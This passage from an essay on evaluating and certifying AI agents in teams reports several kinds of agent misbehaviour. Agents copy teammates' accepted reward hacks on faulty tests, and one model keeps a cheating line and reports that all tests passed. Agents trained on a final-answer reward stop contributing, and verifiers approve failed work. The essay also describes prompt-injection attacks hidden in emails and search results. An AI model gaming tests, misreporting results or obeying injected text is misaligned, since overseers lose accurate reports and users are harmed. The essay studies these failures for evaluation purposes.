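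People with low solo ability gained the most from the AI, partly because the best solvers had less room to improve. If we subtracted each person's solo result from their result with the AI, weak solvers would tend to look like the best collaborators, as Agent30 did. In some of their analysis, Riedl and Weidmann avoid this by using only the part of a person's ability with the AI that solo ability doesn't predict. Like the reference agents in soccer, this compares people of equal solo skill.

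They also looked for habits that might explain the difference. People whose prompts took more account of what the AI knew did better when working with it, but it was unclear whether they also did better alone. This fits the earlier finding about recognizing emotions. But the prompts that were rated also produced the AI's answers, so the ratings may just reflect clear writing.

A person's ability to work with one AI may not carry over to another, even when that ability is measured well. Riedl and Weidmann reanalyzed an experiment in which people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't discuss it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Participants also differed greatly in how readily they followed the advice. Someone who always follows it will look like an excellent collaborator if the AI is accurate and a poor one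 if it is unreliable.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Many tests of ad hoc teamwork don't try to separate skill from teamwork. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) reports an agent's average score with held-out partners. The Hanabi challenge of Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) and the 2026 test with 12 held-out partners report similar team scores.

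The 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues comes closer to separating skill from teamwork, because it scores a model as a teammate only on tasks the model has already solved alone. If the model then fails with a teammate, lack of ability is a less likely explanation. This is simpler than estimating skill and subtracting it, and it doesn't require teams of copies.

However, scoring each model only on tasks it solved alone means that each score covers a different set of tasks. A weak model may solve only the easiest tasks alone, and those may also be easier to do with a difficult teammate. Weak models could then look like better teammates than they are, for a different reason from Agent30. Comparing models only on tasks that all of them can solve alone would remove this advantage but leave out the hardest tasks. Repeating the solo attempts would also help, since a model that solved a task once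 by luck may fail the next time with any teammate or alone.

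## When a partner does the weak agent's work

Agent30, the slow soccer robot, lost by much less in mixed teams than in teams of its own copies because its partners did most of the playing. An agent is carried if its team scores well although the agent adds little or nothing. To test for this, an evaluator can replace the agent with one that does nothing. If the team scores well with the original agent and about as well with the idle one, the original agent's partners are carrying it.

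Replacing an agent with an idle one is a form of leave-one-out, and it also undervalues a capable agent whose partner can cover for it. If two cooks can each fill every order alone, idling either one leaves the total unchanged, so each seems to rely on the other. Running the agent with an idle partner as well shows whether the agent is weak or can do the work itself. The table shows how many of 100 orders agents A and B might fill in three kitchens.

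| | A is carried | Either could do the job | The job needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Idle agent with B | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| A with an idle agent | 10 | 98 | 0 |

The last column is an example of required cooperation, where a team can't finish the task unless every member takes part, so no agent can leave all its work to its partners. But the idle test credits each agent with the whole score, as with the locked file and the key, so it can't distinguish a good agent from a barely adequate one.

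The result also depends on what the evaluator measures. In the middle column, A may fill half the orders whenever it is present, which would show up in B's working time but not in the number of orders. The idle agent must also keep out of B's way, or A will look useful by comparison.

### Two kitchens

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is Helping Whom?* that a person may make up for an idle or inflexible AI agent, so that a high team score hides the agent's faults. They studied this in the game Overcooked, where two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve. They recruited 36 people, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study, to play with four kinds of agent (COLE, FCP, HSP and MEP), all trained with varied populations of partners.

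One kitchen requires cooperation because a counter separates the cook who can reach the onions and dishes from the cook who can reach the pots. In the other kitchen, either cook can do the whole job alone, though passing onions across the middle saves walking.

Biswas and colleagues measured cooperation by counting what they call constructive interdependencies. An onion passed across the counter counts as one if it meets these conditions:

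1. Cook A puts the onion on the counter, which makes it true that an onion is there.
2. Cook B picks it up, which is possible only because an onion is there.
3. The onion ends up in a soup that the team serves.
4. The onion doesn't go in a circle. A never gets it back in the same state, and B didn't have it in that state before.

In the kitchen that required cooperation, the number of these exchanges correlated at 0.81 with the human-agent teams' reward, compared with 0.19 in the other kitchen. In that second kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120 when they played with their own copies, but COLE's teams averaged 10.23 exchanges and HSP's averaged 1.82. When COLE played with people there, its teams scored 76 on average with fewer than two exchanges.

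The 0.81 is unsurprising, because reward and the exchange count measured nearly the same thing in the kitchen that required cooperation. A soup there earns 20 points and needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which works out to 5 points per exchange. The human teams averaged about that with every kind of agent. HSP's teams, for example, scored 60.55 points with 12.05 exchanges, and FCP's scored 35.34 with 7.06. The 0.19 is more informative, because it shows that a good score is a poor guide to how much the cooks exchanged when they had a choice.

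Biswas and colleagues also report that the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of people's attempts to cooperate in the second kitchen, compared with 37% to 41% in the first. Putting an onion on the counter counts as an attempt, though a person may do that just to free their hands.

### Cooks who work side by side

A low exchange count doesn't prove that one cook is doing the other's work. Suppose two cooks work at separate pots and serve three soups each. They exchange nothing, yet removing either one would halve the team's output. The table compares this team with two others that also serve six soups.

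| | Exchanges | Soups served | Soups with an idle cook in A's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B cook side by side | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A stands about while B cooks | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A passes B onions that B could fetch as quickly | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The exchange count is the same for the first two teams and highest for the third, where A's help makes no difference. The idle test identifies only the first team as needing A.

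Biswas and colleagues state that their measure covers tasks in which one agent's action prepares another's, not tasks in which agents pool separate work. Two copies of FCP scored 60 in the second kitchen with no constructive exchanges, and the measure can't show whether both copies cooked or one did everything. None of the test partners was idle, so the low counts show that the cooks seldom relied on each other but not who made the soup.

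In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues trained three kinds of agent with an extra reward for constructive exchanges. The agents exchanged more, while their task scores stayed about the same. The researchers take this as a sign that training can encourage cooperation without lowering task scores, but the extra exchanges also did not clearly help the agents make more soup. An agent that will work with people might still benefit from the habit, since people may lose trust in a partner that ignores them, but the task scores alone are no reason to encourage it.

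### One agent stops contributing

Training can lead a capable agent to leave the work to its partner. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs in which one agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem and the other works through the steps. After training with a reward for the final answer, the second agent often wrote nothing or copied the plan, which left the planner to do almost all the reasoning. Both agents were the same model with different instructions, so the second agent was no weaker than the planner.

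The researchers measured each agent's influence by making the model ignore one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had considerable influence before training, but the second agent's dropped sharply afterwards. The pair's score on MATH500 fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Instructions against trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 and restored part of the second agent's influence.

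They trace the problem partly to the training formula, which divides the learning signal from each run by the number of turns. If a two-turn run and a six-turn run both succeed, then, other things being equal, each turn gets half the signal in the short run and a sixth in the long one, so training reinforces the short run's turns three times as strongly. Early in training, runs with empty or copied replies tended to be shorter, which gave them an advantage. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't end it.

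A low influence score is a reason to run the idle test, but it can't replace the test. A careful check that confirms a correct plan may hardly change the next message, while a confident mistake may change it a lot.

Agents that contribute little also appear in a wider collection of runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 456 runs in which agents failed to exchange or challenge ideas properly. In 186 of them, an agent added little, for example by repeating others, abstaining or leaving its answer blank. This was the most common of the six types of failure.

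### Repairs, easy roles and the best of several attempts

A partner may also redo the agent's work after the agent has finished. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested teams with a Planner that reads the full requirements, an Executor that edits the files and a Verifier that approves or rejects the result. In one version only the prompts set these roles, and in another the operating system enforced them. Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 256 times in the first version and 72 times in the second, yet the pass rates weren't clearly different. A pass in the first version may therefore result more from the Verifier's coding than from the Executor's.

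Enforced permissions bring the task closer to required cooperation, because no single agent can read the full requirements, edit the files and approve the result. They prevent a partner from taking over the weak agent's job, but not from giving it very detailed instructions.

A stronger model doesn't always repair a weaker one's misconduct. In one part of the teamwork benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a model takes over a session in which a weaker model has cheated on a coding test, gone along with misconduct or written a false record. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. When the repair succeeds, someone who checks only the final result won't see the first model's misconduct. But the leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the cheat was still in the final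 code. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, noticed that a test was wrong but kept the line written to satisfy it and reported that all tests passed.

The agent that checks others' work may add little. With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average partial score on 155 tasks by 5.5 points. Across the role-mixing experiments, Verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the automatic tests, excluding cases with no verdict. But *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalyzed runs of six models on 28 of the benchmark's tasks, found that removing the Verifier lowered the share of complete passes by 11 to 12 points. The two analyses used different models, tasks and measures, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from counting partial successes.

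A formal requirement can also make an agent look important. Under the default grading, a run passes only if someone writes a final sign-off. Full teams passed 35.4% of the time, and a single agent with all the information passed 15.9%. The single agent often failed because it never wrote the sign-off. When *Global Coherence* counted runs that lacked only the sign-off as passes, the teams passed 36.0% of the time and the single agent 31.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

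The idle test can give a weak agent too much credit for an easy role. Suppose a coordinator does all the research and leaves the weak agent only to save the finished report in the right folder. With an idle agent in that role, the client gets no report, so the test credits the weak agent with the entire result. A better baseline is a short script that saves files. People can end up in such roles too. In Kim and colleagues' study of 40 sessions, participants working with AI agents often did little more than quickly approve the result.

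If a system keeps only the best of several agents' attempts, a weak agent shares credit for every success. Suppose a strong agent solves 80% of problems and a weak one solves 20%, independently of each other. Together they solve 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 84%, of which the weak agent adds only 4 percentage points. If the weak agent solves only problems that the strong agent also solves, it adds nothing.

An agent with a low average may still contribute something. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model had the higher success rate on 627 of 7,424 problems, or 8.4%, and it solved some problems that the larger one never solved. Each rate comes from a limited number of attempts, so luck probably accounts for some of these cases.

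### Steering a weaker model through a maze

A partner can improve an agent's results just by organizing the conversation. *The Collaboration Gap* is the best study of this, although its 32 models are now more than a year old. In its task, two agents each get a map of the same maze with about half the cells hidden, and they must agree on every move. If the shortest route has *a* steps and the agents stop *b* steps from the goal, their score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, which is 1 if they reach the goal and 0 if they end no closer than they started.

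Working alone with the whole map, about half the models were nearly perfect. When they instead received the two incomplete maps, still working alone, about a third did markedly worse, which shows that merging the maps is itself difficult. Almost all the models did worse again when each had only one incomplete map and had to work with a copy of itself that had the other. Performance dropped most for smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

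The mixed pairs show how much a partner can change an agent's score. In this table, the better model in each pair is the one that scored higher when paired with a copy of itself.

| Better and weaker model | Two copies of the better | Two copies of the weaker | Mixed, better begins | Mixed, weaker begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and gpt-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| gpt-5 and gpt-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
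| grok-3-mini and gpt-4.1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The effect is even larger if we count only complete solutions. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini solved 1% of the mazes, while gpt-4.1-mini and o3 together solved 52% when o3 started and 31% when gpt-4.1-mini started. Someone who saw only the 52% would badly overrate gpt-4.1-mini as a partner. But gpt-4.1-mini doesn't meet the definition of a carried agent, because o3 needs its partner's half of the map, which an idle partner would never provide.

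Another experiment separates the effect of steering a partner from the effect of doing its work. The researchers let o3 write the opening message to a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. The message substantially raised the scores of both gpt-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own incomplete map when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the route. It set out a system of coordinates and asked for the missing cells. After that, the weaker models mostly had to follow instructions.

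The reverse order worked less well. When two weak models started and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer the two had already talked. A strong partner may be better at preventing confusion than at clearing it up, perhaps because o3 tends to adopt its partner's way of describing the maze.

The best solver isn't always the best partner for a weaker agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote short messages, which worked with a copy of itself but less well with Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker solver that wrote more, scored 0.71 with Flash-Lite when Flash went first, compared with 0.54 for Pro.

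Newer models also score higher when they work with stronger ones. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents share findings through a common store of notes. The researchers started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and added DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 one at a time. In the full team, the weaker models beat their solo scores by more than ten points, while Kimi, the strongest, gained a few. A score that Qwen earns with access to Kimi's notes is therefore a poor guide to how it would score without them.

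### Capable agents that look weak

A partner can also hide an agent's ability. In the maze study, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with its own copy but 0.86 with Gemini 2.5 Flash when Flash began. Flash scored 0.76 with its own copy, so Sonnet was at least as good a partner for Flash as Flash itself. Like agent R in the cross-play matrix, Sonnet would have looked weak if judged only on self-play. The two Sonnet copies sometimes kept asking each other to confirm the last move instead of proposing the next one. At other times they split up to explore separately, which the scoring software couldn't interpret, so the test itself caused part of the low score.

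Discussion can make a team's answer worse than its best member's. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had four models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% of that member's score. Telling the team who knew most about a question didn't close the gap, because the members tended to compromise between expert and non-expert views.

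The same habit can compensate for a bad agent. When Pappu and colleagues instructed one member to sabotage the team, the results hardly got worse. A team score could therefore make the expert look less able than it is and the saboteur look harmless.

A strong agent may fail because its partner can't use its help. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that pairing a strong model with a weak one sometimes gave worse results than pairing two weak ones. The paper suggests that the weak model ignored, simplified or misread the strong model's complicated reasoning. If so, giving the weak model shorter instructions might help more than giving it a stronger partner.

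Even two capable agents can hinder each other. In *CooperBench*, by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), two coding agents each add a different feature to the same program, and the team succeeds only if both features work once the changes are combined. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as a single agent adding both features. They sent vague or late messages, broke promises and overwrote each other's changes. The solo results show that many of these failures weren't due to a lack of coding skill.

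Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted 155 tasks by how well a single agent had done. The full team beat the single agent by 15.7 points on the hardest fifth but trailed it by 6.8 to 10.1 points on the easiest three fifths. Some of this is probably luck, because a task on which the single agent had a lucky run is more likely to end up in an easy group, and any second attempt at it would tend to score lower. Comparing the team with a fresh run of the single agent would remove this bias.

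When an agent scores higher after a partner swap, the swap alone can't show whether the old partner held it back or the new one is doing its work. Suppose A scores 20 with B and 80 with C. If C scores 78 with an idle partner, C is doing nearly all the work. If C scores only 30 with an idle partner, A is making a contribution that didn't show when it worked with B. On a task that requires cooperation, C would score zero with any idle partner, so the evaluator would need to compare A with a weak but active agent.

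## Can an agent be certified apart from its partners?

A buyer who can't run all these tests may want a certificate instead, meaning a statement from an evaluator that an agent has certain properties. The argument against certifying an agent on its own has three premises:

1. The evaluator tests the agent with certain partners.
2. After the sale, the agent works with other partners.
3. The agent's behavior depends on its partners.

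The test results therefore might not hold after the sale, though each premise is true of only some certificates.

An evaluator can establish some properties by inspecting the software around the agent, without choosing any partners. A buyer who always runs the same team can ask for a certificate for the whole team, but the certificate lapses when any partner changes.

Agents vary widely in how much their behavior depends on their partners. A partner's implementation made little difference to the Other-Play agents that Wolski and colleagues tested. In *The Collaboration Gap*, by contrast, gpt-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than the two did together, so even the lower of their scores with copies would have overestimated the pair's performance. The odds of a disagreement were also 40% lower between copies than in mixed pairs, so a developer who tests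 an agent only with its own copies will probably see fewer conflicts than its customers do.

### Limits that hold with any partner

Suppose a company's payment software blocks any refund above $42. No partner can talk the agent into refunding $50, because the agent has no way to issue that refund. An evaluator can confirm this by examining the payment software and the agent's access to it.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each proposed action against written rules before the tool runs, without using a language model. A rule can refer to earlier actions, for example by forbidding a refund until somebody has approved it.

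ContrAgent was tested on customer service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. It raised the share of forbidden tasks correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91% to 90%. Putting the rules in the agent's prompt blocked 94% of forbidden tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 45% with the weaker Flash-Lite, whereas ContrAgent blocked 98% with both. These tests changed the model, not the partner, but the same reasoning applies to changing the partner because the check evaluates the proposed action, not what led the agent to propose it.

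Such limits cover only actions that a rule can describe. Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks in which text hidden in emails or search results misdirected an agent, as a hostile partner's message might. The rules cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example because they affected only the agent's written reply. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves. A refund agent could likewise pay $40 to the wrong customer because a partner misread the order.

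Limits on individual agents don't automatically limit the team. If five agents can each refund $42, a customer who asks all five might get $210. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a more serious example from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024). Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when combined, compared with under 3% when they worked separately, which shows that two models can each pass a safety test that the pair would fail. That research concerned adversaries who combine models on purpose, so the 43% isn't an estimate of how often accidents happen.

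A certificate that names no partners can therefore cover what an agent is unable to do. The same reasoning does not extend to whether the agent will do good work or follow a rule that no software enforces.

### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how partners affect an agent's willingness to follow a rule. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, meaning Vaid fixed the design and analysis in writing beforehand.

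Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. The system accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

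Agents using gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When they saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. A certificate based on the solo test would have badly underestimated cheating among agents that saw an accepted cheat.

Not all of this difference comes from the partner. The team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The 94% and 4% also come from live teams, where a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its teammates to cheat too. A later experiment allowed a cleaner comparison by controlling the number of accepted cheats in the record. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

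| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The effect of a single teammate is still very large for all three models. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. So behavior under this kind of influence is partly a property of the model, and a certificate could usefully report it. That behavior may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study, *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems*, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

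Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method, and a rejected cheat still provides the method.

An agent's earlier partners can also matter. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, although the new record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. An evaluator should therefore test whether an agent behaves differently after a bad partnership, unless the agent starts every job with a clean memory.

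In networks of 256 agents, where the code had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task in the study was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the size of the effect in other kinds of work is unknown.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers face the same difficulty with machines built from separately made parts, and one of their answers is the assume-guarantee contract. The maker of a part guarantees a property G, provided that everything around the part satisfies an assumption A. For an agent, Xiao and colleagues count the actions of other agents as part of its surroundings. In symbols, an agent M meets its contract if

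behaviors of M ⊆ G ∪ (not A)

Everything the agent might do must therefore either satisfy G or happen in a situation where A is false.

Suppose a refund agent assumes that a policy service sends valid authorizations, and guarantees to pay no more than the authorized amount. If the service sends a forged authorization for $500 and the agent pays it, the company loses $500 even though the agent kept its contract. An investigator can see from the log that the assumption failed, not the guarantee.

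Contracts can save a lot of testing because one agent's guarantee can serve as another's assumption. Suppose a writer guarantees that every figure in a report comes with its source, and a checker, assuming this, guarantees to find every figure that differs from its source. Together they will find all such errors, even if nobody has tested them as a pair. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines guarantees in this way and notes that engineers can reuse the proofs for individual modules but must still check whether a particular combination is compatible.

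In many teams, the agents all depend on one another. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each agent assume that all the others meet their obligations. Such circular promises need careful wording. Suppose the writer and the checker each promise to follow a rule if the other does. Both keep their promises even when neither follows the rule.

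This gap disappears if each agent makes a stronger promise, to follow the rule at every step as long as the other has followed it at all earlier steps. Both must then follow it at the first step, because there are no earlier ones, and so also at the second, and so on.

### Assumptions about ordinary language

A program can easily check an assumption such as "the partner sends a number between 0 and 100". Agents that talk in ordinary language need assumptions about what their partners mean, and Vaid's experiments show that these are hard even to state.

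Assuming that partners tell the truth isn't enough to certify an agent. When the system labeled a cheat "accepted", the label was accurate, because the code had passed the visible tests. Assuming that no partner cheats isn't enough either. With six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The effect of one message also depends on the others. After the same warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label and 82% if it was labeled "accepted". The assumption would therefore have to cover combinations of messages as well as individual ones.

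Checking the assumption is just as difficult. A program can check whether a partner's message contains the word "approved", but not whether the approval is genuine or applies to this refund. A language model could judge the meaning, but it would sometimes be wrong, and a partner that can mislead the agent might mislead that model too.

It may be easier to make some violations impossible. A team could require partners to fill in a fixed form, or remove rejected code from the shared record, an option Vaid suggests testing. Agents would then lose some of the flexibility that makes ordinary language useful.

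Another approach is to weaken the guarantee to a probability. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of checks on a single agent, where each layer guarantees its result with a certain probability if the previous layer worked. The same calculation applies to agents in a line. If each of three agents produces acceptable work 98% of the time when it receives acceptable work, the whole line succeeds about 94% of the time (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98).

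However, the 98% depends on which acceptable work the agent receives. Suppose a checker finds 99% of errors in short reports and 80% in long ones, and its contract allows both. Its success rate is 99% with a partner that writes only short reports and 80% with one that writes only long reports. A single probability therefore depends on the partner pool even when every partner satisfies the assumption. An evaluator could instead guarantee the lowest rate, 80%, but would first have to discover that the checker does worst on long reports.

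Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover messages between agents. They also want guarantees to weaken gradually when a partner slightly violates an assumption. That requires measuring how far one behavior is from another, and nobody has a suitable measure for meaning in language. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for verifying a multi-agent system from its parts, and it lists contracts for language-model agents as an open problem. For now, contracts work best for tool use and fixed message formats.

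### How many partners to test

If contracts can't cover an agent's behavior, the evaluator has to test it with real partners. Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Twenty agent types form 190 pairs, 1,140 trios and 4,845 teams of four. Certifying one of them means testing it in 19 pairs and 171 trios. *The Collaboration Gap* used at least 50 runs for each mixed pair. At 50 runs each, the 1,140 trios would take 57,000 runs, even without varying which agent speaks first.

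An evaluator can draw partners at random instead. Suppose the agent works with 30 of them and never fails. If it would fail with a share p of all partners, the probability of this clean result is

(1 − p)^30

This equals 5% when p is 0.095, so at 95% confidence the agent could still fail with almost 10% of partners. The table shows how slowly this limit falls.

| Partners tested without a failure | Share of partners with which the agent could still fail |
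|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the agent fails with just one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%.

Running the same 30 partners thousands of times doesn't lower the limit below 9.5%, because it adds no new partners. But with too few runs per partner, testers can miss a bad partnership. If the agent fails in one run out of five with a bad partner, five runs will include at least one failure only 67% of the time, so the limit after a clean result rises from 9.5% to 14%.

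The calculation also assumes that the partners are independent draws. If the 30 partners are variants of only five models, and variants of the same model behave alike, the evaluator has in effect tested five partners. The agent could then fail with up to 45% of models. Even different models may have similar faults, because leading models share much of their training data, as Bensalem and colleagues note.

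In Vaid's study, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of 84 cases. If the cases were independent, its true rate of cheating in that situation could be at most 3.5%. But the cases came from 14 problems, each run six times. If repeats of a problem always turn out the same way, there are only 14 independent tests, and Claude could cheat on up to 19% of such problems.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to partners like those in the draw. It doesn't cover a model released next year or a partner that an attacker chooses because it makes the agent fail.

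### What current rules assess

Current laws and standards mostly assess models, systems or developers, with few requirements about how an agent behaves with different partners.

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents fall under the rules for AI systems and for general-purpose models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a company builds an agent on another company's model, the model's provider therefore has duties for the model and the agent's provider has duties for the system. Systems for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, face the strictest requirements, which take effect in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system.

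The EU rules do take some account of partners. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, count linked agents that together serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so according to Nugteren a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. This approach suits a team that one company controls, but it doesn't cover separately owned agents that interact while working.

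The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Under Article 72(2), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, this must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Recital 155 adds interaction with other devices and software. However, each provider sees only its own part of an interaction, and Nugteren notes that the Act gives providers no way to share what they find.

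Providers of high-risk systems have to analyze reasonably foreseeable risks before sale. Nugteren argues that providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as agents from different companies increasingly work together, even though providers can't test every possible partner. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists collusion and poor coordination among the tendencies to evaluate. But testing one model by itself can't reveal behavior that arises only between models.

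In the United States, state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't certify individual agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing security guidelines that treat single agents and multi-agent systems as separate cases. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described both as proposed use cases. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in agencies' language.) NIST also has an agent standards program, which ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes as covering industry standards, shared protocols, and research on security and identity. This work could help establish which agent took part in an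 interaction and what it had access to, but it is less likely to show how well the agent works with others.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish miscoordination, conflict and collusion as types of failure. They recommend testing models in groups, including for dangerous abilities that emerge only when models interact, and checking how well the results match real deployments.

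Nugteren proposes testing how agents respond to competition, conflicting instructions and partners with different goals, in test environments shared by several providers. Model providers would have to disclose when they had done no multi-agent testing. The companies that build and run the final systems would do most of the testing, because they know more about which partners the agent will meet. This division makes sense, although a small company may lack both the money and the access to rival agents that it would need.

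### What a useful certificate would contain

A certificate for one agent can still be useful if it describes the test conditions. The following is an invented certificate for an agent that checks reports written by other agents.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Named versions of the model, harness, prompt and tools; memory cleared before each report |
| Enforced limits | Can read reports and sources but can't edit or send them |
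| Partner pool | 30 writers, drawn at random from the 400 on one marketplace; 20 reports each |
| Average result | Finds 78% of planted errors |
| Worst result | Finds 52% with one writer, confirmed by a rerun |
| Baseline | A simple script finds 45% on average, and 50% with that same writer |
| Serious failures | Never approved a report merely because the writer claimed prior approval; could still do so with up to 10% of the marketplace's writers |
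| Not tested | Larger teams; writers that try to deceive the checker |
| Retest | After any change to the agent, when new writers supply 10% of the reports, or after six months |

The agent finds 33 percentage points more errors than the baseline script on average, but only 2 points more with its worst partner. Without the baseline, an agent that contributes little could receive an impressive certificate because of its partners' work. The worst result comes from only the 30 writers tested, and the agent may do worse with some of the other 370. The certificate also needs a separate entry for every property that matters to the buyer, since the medical-team audit showed that a good accuracy score can accompany a poor ethics score.

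Any change to the agent is a reason to retest it. Bensalem and colleagues state that a new model requires new estimates of every probability, even if the contract stays the same. Retesting may take less work when a guarantee rests on a proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes tracing a change, such as a payment provider's new access policy, to the contracts that rely on it. It is harder to decide when to retest agents that learn from their work, because they have no obvious moment of change. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification seems to be written for a distinct event, and Nugteren asks for guidance on when gradual learning should count as one. Giving certificates a fixed expiry date is a crude but practical solution.

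The agent may also need a retest because its partners have changed. Suppose it could fail with up to 9.5% of the original writers, and 10% of its reports now come from new kinds of writers that nobody has tested. In the worst case, it fails with all the new ones. If the original writers remain in the same proportions, the share of its reports that come from writers with which it could fail is then at most

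0.9 × 9.5% + 10% = 18.6%

The limit has almost doubled, although the agent has not changed. A buyer who can accept a limit of 20% would need a new test before untested writers supplied about 12% of the reports.
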